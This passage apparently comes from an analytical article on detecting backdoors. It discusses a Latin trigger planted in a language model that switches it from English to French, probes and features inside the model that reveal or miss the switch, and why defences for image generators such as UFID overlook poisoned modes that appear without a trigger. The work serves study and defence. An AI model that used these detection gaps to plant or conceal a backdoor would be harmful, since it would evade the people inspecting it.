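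Some features responded reliably to prompts with the trigger, which makes them good detectors, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Features in the residual stream, the main channel carrying information between layers, had more effect. Switching some of them off could suppress the change of language, and switching some on could produce it without the trigger. A defender who found such features might therefore be able to disable a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

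Antoun and colleagues already knew the trigger, so they could compare prompts with and without it. Someone checking a downloaded model for an unknown trigger has no triggered prompts to compare. The planted behaviour, a harmless change of language, was also easy to recognise. The result is useful for studying or monitoring a known backdoor, but it doesn't show that a defender could reconstruct an unknown trigger.

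A defender who has correctly guessed the planted behaviour can also miss it when examining the model's internal activity. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a nine-token Latin trigger during pretraining that makes the model switch from English to French. Simple classifiers trained to recognise a language from the model's internal activity still identified the triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers. The signal to switch was in a form that these classifiers didn't measure, so a defender who searched the middle layers for signs of French would have missed it.

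### Modes without a trigger

None of these methods is designed for a harmful mode that appears on ordinary inputs. Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion look only for a pattern in the starting noise, and an attacker must control the training procedure to plant one. Mo and colleagues exclude attacks through prompts or poisoned training pictures, which they say are easy to defend against by cleaning up the text encoder or having people inspect the data. That seems optimistic, given how few people noticed the logos in the Silent Branding Attack.

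Suppose the publisher's generator has learned from poisoned data to answer a quarter of badger requests with a cigarette advertisement. Its starting noise contains no special pattern, and it was never trained to respond to one. Even a perfect search would correctly find no trigger, but the generator would still show children cigarette advertisements.

UFID would probably miss the problem too. If each altered version of a badger request has a 25% chance of producing an advertisement, only about one pair of pictures in 16 would both be advertisements. Suppose two advertisements have a similarity of 0.9 and every other pair has a similarity of 0.5. The average similarity would rise only from 0.5 to 0.525, which is unlikely to cross a threshold set to let ordinary requests through. If advertisements appeared every time, the average would reach 0.9 and UFID might well reject the request. UFID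 is therefore most likely to overlook a mode that appears only some of the time.
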